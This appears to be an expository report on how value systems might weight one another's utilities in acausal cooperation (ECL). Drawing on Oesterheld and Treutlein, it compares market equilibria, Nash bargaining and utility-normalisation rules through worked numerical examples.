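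Oesterheld argues that agents who favor themselves in this way miss gains from trade. Suppose two agents are in the same position, and each can produce 10 units of utility for herself or 11 for the other. If each counts the other's utility at 80% of her own, she values helping the other at 8.8, so both help themselves and get 10. With equal weights, they would help each other and get 11 each.

A shared objective is also easy to act on when utilities are additively separable, because the weighted sum then splits into one part for each world. Suppose Alice's utility has weight 1 and Bob's has weight w. In each world, the sum is largest when the amount s spent on Bob's cause satisfies w/√(2s) = 1, or s = w²/2. With w = 2, Alice and Bob each spend 2 units on Bob's cause, and neither has to know what the other does. At the market price of 1, Alice was indifferent between many ways of using her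 units, but the weights determine exactly how much she should give.

### Every efficient outcome has its weights

Treutlein proves that if utilities are additively separable and all players maximize the same weighted sum of utilities, with positive weights, the outcome is Pareto optimal. If players use different weights and each world's set of possible payoffs has a smooth boundary, the outcome is not Pareto optimal. The players then trade off one person's utility against another's at different rates, so a change in both worlds could benefit everyone.

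Treutlein also uses the converse, that every Pareto optimal outcome maximizes some common weighted sum. This holds whenever the set of possible payoffs is convex, which it is if players can randomize. The weights may not be unique at a corner of the set's boundary.

A Walrasian equilibrium that is Pareto optimal must therefore also maximize a weighted sum of the traders' utilities, with weights that depend on their budgets. If the last unit of money trader i spends adds λ_i to her utility, her weight is 1/λ_i, because moving a little money between traders then leaves the weighted sum unchanged. At the market price for Alice and Bob, the last unit of money adds 1 to Alice's utility and about 0.45 to Bob's, so Bob's weight is about 2.24 times Alice's.

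In the economy where everyone has logarithmic returns, λ_i is one divided by the trader's wealth, so her weight equals her wealth, which depends only on the measure of her worlds. Weighting value systems by the measure of the worlds their adherents control therefore gives the same outcome as calculating prices.

The market and the shared objective can thus lead to the same outcome, and the dispute is over where the weights on each party's utility come from. In a market they come from endowments, but they could also come from a bargaining rule or from some way of putting everyone's utility on a common scale.

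### Putting utilities on a common scale

Giving everyone equal weight has no definite meaning until someone chooses a scale for each person's utility. Multiplying Bob's utility by ten, for example, gives him ten times as much influence on an unweighted sum. Equal weights leave him with a utility of 2 on the original scale, less than the 3.16 he has without trade, but after the multiplication all 15 units go to his cause and Alice gets nothing.

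The table compares several rules in this economy. Treutlein gives the allocation for the Nash bargaining solution, in which about 8.15 of Alice's units and 3.15 of Bob's go to Alice's cause. All other figures, including the payoffs and weights, are calculated here from Treutlein's setup.

| Rule | Bob's weight if Alice's is 1 | Units for Bob's cause in each world | Alice's utility | Bob's utility |
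|---|---|---|---|---|
| No trade | – | 0 in hers, 5 in his | 10 | 3.16 |
| Equal weights on the original scales | 1 | 0.5 | 14 | 2 |
| Nash bargaining solution | 1.92 | 1.85 | 11.31 | 3.84 |
| Equal ranges | 1.96 | 1.93 | 11.14 | 3.93 |
| Market equilibrium | 2.24 | 2.5 | 10 | 4.47 |
| Equal variances | 2.5 | 3.13 | 8.75 | 5 |

Only weights between about 1.58 and 2.24 leave both at least as well off as without trade. The market outcome corresponds to a weight at the upper end of this range.

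The rule of equal ranges rescales each utility function so that its worst possible value is 0 and its best is 1. It works well for Alice and Bob, but Oesterheld gives two cases in which it doesn't. In the first, a millionaire and a beggar count equally, so the millionaire gives up half her resources and gets little in return. In the second, one agent cares mostly about something that is very rarely attainable, while another divides all outcomes into good and bad. Almost every decision can move the second agent's utility from 0 to 1, so the compromise usually favors her over the first.

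Making the variances equal is meant to correct for this. The variance measures how much an agent's utility typically differs between outcomes. As Treutlein reports, MacAskill, Cotton-Barratt and Ord showed that under strong assumptions of ignorance, this rule makes every voter equally likely to change a collective decision. But it doesn't guarantee that everyone gains from cooperating. In Treutlein's counterexample, two players each choose between two actions:

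| | Player 2 chooses a2 | Player 2 chooses b2 |
|---|---|---|
| Player 1 chooses a1 | 0, 0 | −3, −1 |
| Player 1 chooses b1 | −1, 3 | −4, 2 |

Each cell gives player 1's utility and then player 2's. Without a compromise, they choose a1 and a2, and both get 0. If all four outcomes are equally likely, the two utilities have the same variance, so the rule gives them equal weight. The sum is then highest when player 1 chooses b1, which gives her a utility of −1 and player 2 a utility of 3.

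The example is less damaging than it looks, because nothing player 2 can do would give player 1 more than 0. No rule could have made both players better off, and Treutlein elsewhere excludes such cases by assuming that everyone can gain. But the objection also holds for Alice and Bob, who can both gain. If every way of dividing each stock of resource is equally likely, the standard deviation of Alice's utility is 2.5 times that of Bob's. The rule therefore gives Bob a weight of 2.5, and Alice ends up with 8.75 instead of 10, so she would do better to refuse. A different assumption about which divisions are likely would lead to different weights, and it isn't obvious which assumption distant agents would choose.

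Oesterheld prefers that everyone gain equally from the compromise. He suggests that gains should perhaps be proportional to the resources each value system contributes. Otherwise, an agent with very common values has little reason to join, since others who share her values will already have secured a place for them. *Commenting on MSR, Part 2*, a Center on Long-Term Risk blog post that uses an older name for ECL, sets the weights in the same way, perhaps adjusted for power.

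Equal gains still require a common scale. On their original scales, Alice and Bob gain equally when her utility is 10.89 and his is 4.05. If Bob's utility is multiplied by ten, they gain equally when hers is 12.15 and his is 3.38 on his original scale. Oesterheld points out that a mistake about the scale matters less here than with equal weights, because both traders gain on either scale.

### When the weights leave the division open

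Many outcomes can maximize the same weighted sum. Oesterheld illustrates this with three players who own cakes and can send them to one another. Their utilities are linear, and in the table each cake of a player's less-preferred flavor is worth 1 to that player. The market and Nash figures are this report's own calculations.

| | Owns | Preference | Utility without trade | Utility at market prices | Utility in the Nash solution |
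|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Player 1 | 1 strawberry, 1 vanilla | Likes vanilla twice as much | 3 | 5 | 4.83 |
| Player 2 | 3 vanilla | Likes strawberry four times as much | 3 | 8 | 6.67 |
| Player 3 | 1 strawberry | Likes both equally | 1 | 1.5 | 1.92 |

Oesterheld observes that no set of weights reliably benefits all three players. The weighted sum of utilities is highest when all the cakes of each flavor go to the player who gets the most weighted utility per cake from that flavor. There are only two flavors, so at least one player gets nothing unless two players tie.

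If two players' weighted values for a good tie for highest, maximizing the weighted sum doesn't determine which of them gets it. Suppose the weights on players 1, 2 and 3 are 2, 1 and 4. A vanilla cake then adds 4 to the sum whether player 1 or player 3 eats it, and a strawberry cake adds 4 whether player 2 or player 3 eats it. The market outcome, the Nash solution and giving all six cakes to player 3 all produce the highest possible total, 24.

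In a market, the players' budgets determine how the cakes are divided. The only equilibrium price of a strawberry cake is 1.5 vanilla cakes. At that price, player 3 can sell her strawberry cake for 1.5 vanilla cakes, player 2 can buy both strawberry cakes with his three vanilla cakes, and player 1 ends up with 2.5 vanilla cakes. With linear values, cooperators who share an objective would therefore still need a rule for what each player is owed.

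### Weights chosen before the facts are known

Weights also depend on when the cooperators choose them. In another of Oesterheld's examples, each of two agents will be able to give herself one cake or give the other agent 1.2 cakes. All the cakes will have the same flavor, but the agents don't yet know which. Agent 1 likes strawberry twice as much as vanilla, and agent 2 has the opposite preference.

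If the agents choose equal weights before they know the flavor, all the cake will go to whoever likes that flavor more. With both flavors equally likely, each expects a utility of 2.2, compared with 1.5 if each helps only herself. But if the flavor turns out to be vanilla, agent 1 gets nothing, although she could have had a cake by refusing to cooperate. If they had chosen weights after learning the flavor, they might have doubled agent 1's weight to reflect how little she likes vanilla. Each would then have sent the other 1.2 cakes, and both would have been 20% better off than if each had helped only herself. But before they know the flavor, each agent's expected utility from this approach is only 1.8.

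In market terms, the choice is between trading before the news and trading after it. Agents who trade before it could include cakes to be delivered only if the flavor is vanilla, and the result would be the same as with equal weights chosen in advance. Oesterheld recommends committing to weights early. CLR doubts that this works in practice, because most people already have some idea whether their values would benefit. If someone commits because she expects to benefit, her choice is little evidence that agents who expect to lose will commit too.

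CLR also warns that a compromise may neglect value systems that are hard to serve. If everyone looks for options that score well on the compromise function, most people may settle for an obvious one that suits many value systems. Someone whose values this option doesn't serve might then lose, even though the weights were meant to give her an equal gain. She depends on others noticing the rare occasions when they could help her a great deal. A market calculation would at least specify how much she should receive, so a plan that neglected her wouldn't balance. Traders who can't simulate her would still struggle to find out what she wants.

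### What the Nash solution does differently

Treutlein prefers to choose an outcome directly and derive the weights from it. The main candidate is the Nash bargaining solution, the only rule that is always efficient, ignores the scale of utilities, treats the players symmetrically and is stable. Stable here means that if some players keep their payoffs and the others bargain again over what remains, everyone's payoff stays the same.

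The Nash solution maximizes the product of the traders' gains, so both traders gain whenever both can. It therefore differs from the market outcome for Alice and Bob, in which Alice gains nothing. In the Nash solution, she gains about 13% and he gains about 22%. The Nash solution is also better for Alice in the economy where she owns 1 unit and Bob owns 6. She gets 2.53 and he gets 4.05, compared with 2 and 4.24 in the market.

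Distant traders might disagree about which rule to use, and Treutlein leaves open how much they would lose. Alice and Bob would lose very little. If Alice follows the Nash solution while Bob follows the market, she spends 1.85 units on his cause and he spends 2.5 on hers. Her utility is then 10.65 and his is 4.16. An efficient plan that gave her the same utility would give him 4.17. Both still gain, though each gets less than under the rule he or she prefers.

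### Prices between utilities

The weights can be read as prices. Near the Nash solution, Alice has to lose about 1.92 units of utility for Bob to gain one. If tokens could buy small moves along the set of efficient outcomes, a unit of Alice's utility would cost 1 token and a unit of Bob's would cost 1.92, so the prices would equal the weights.

Prices of utility differ from prices of goods. A unit of resource in Alice's world trades one for one against a unit in Bob's at every efficient split that leaves neither worse off, while the price of Bob's utility varies from split to split. The price of utility is therefore enough to identify the split, whereas the price of resources identifies it only together with the budgets. But a price of utility holds only for small changes. At a price of 1.92 tokens, giving Bob one more full unit of utility costs Alice about 2.17 tokens, because his returns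 diminish. A trader at market prices, by contrast, can buy as many units of resource as her budget allows at the same price.

Tokens also give a definite meaning to the idea that everyone should gain equally. At the Nash solution, Alice gains 1.31 units of utility, worth 1.31 tokens. Bob gains 0.68 units, worth 1.92 tokens each, so his gain is also worth 1.31 tokens. If they could pay each other in tokens and wanted to split the gains equally, neither would owe the other anything. Multiplying Bob's utility by a constant divides its token price by the same constant, so the result stays the same. At the market outcome, Bob's gain is worth 2.93 tokens and Alice's is worth nothing, so he would owe her about 1.46 tokens.

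In 1963, Harsanyi extended the Nash solution to many players in a way that can be described with such a currency. Each player receives tokens equal to her Shapley value, which is the average amount she adds to a group's worth over all the orders in which the players could join. That worth depends on how well the group would do in a conflict with everyone else, so threats affect the result.

### Paying traders for what they contribute

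With three traders, the Nash solution can reward someone who contributes nothing. In an example from Treutlein, each trader divides her resources between the following options. Each cell lists what traders 1, 2 and 3 get if she puts everything into that option.

| | Serve herself | Serve traders 1 and 2 | Serve everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trader 1 | 3, 0, 0 | 2.5, 2.5, 0 | 2, 2, 2 |
| Trader 2 | 0, 3, 0 | 2.5, 2.5, 0 | 2, 2, 2 |
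| Trader 3 | 0, 0, 3 | 0.5, 0.5, 0 | – |

Without cooperation, each trader gets 3. The Nash solution gives traders 1 and 2 about 4.33 each and trader 3 about 5.67. To reach it, traders 1 and 2 put two thirds of their resources into serving everyone and the rest into serving each other, while trader 3 serves only herself. Yet traders 1 and 2 could get 5 each by leaving her out. Treutlein finds that they could also do better without her under the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, which makes each trader's gain proportional to the largest gain that trader could hope for.

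Both solutions depend only on which payoffs are possible and what happens without a deal, not on who produces the payoffs. Treutlein thinks that the size of each player's contribution should matter for fairness.

In a market, trader 3 would have to buy what she wants. Suppose traders 1 and 2 are serving each other, and she asks one of them to serve everyone instead. She would gain 2, and traders 1 and 2 would each lose half a unit. She could compensate them only by devoting all her resources to them, and she would lose 3 by doing that, so she has no reason to buy. With personalized prices for the options that serve several traders, the market outcome is 5, 5 and 3. Treutlein notes that these payoffs are in the core, so no group has a reason to leave.

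This stability is an advantage of the market model if cooperators are free to form smaller groups. But Treutlein points out that the Nash bargaining solution is also in the core if the disagreement point is. Stability doesn't favor the market for Alice and Bob, because with only two traders, every efficient split that leaves neither worse off is in the core.

Rewarding traders for their contributions does not help badly placed traders such as trader 3. Oesterheld thinks the others should help her if she would help them were their positions reversed.

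A market also does not reward traders for everything their participation makes possible. Alice and Bob are equally necessary, since neither gains anything if the other refuses to trade. A rule that rewarded them on that basis would split the gain, as the Nash solution does, whereas the market only compensates Alice for what she gives up.
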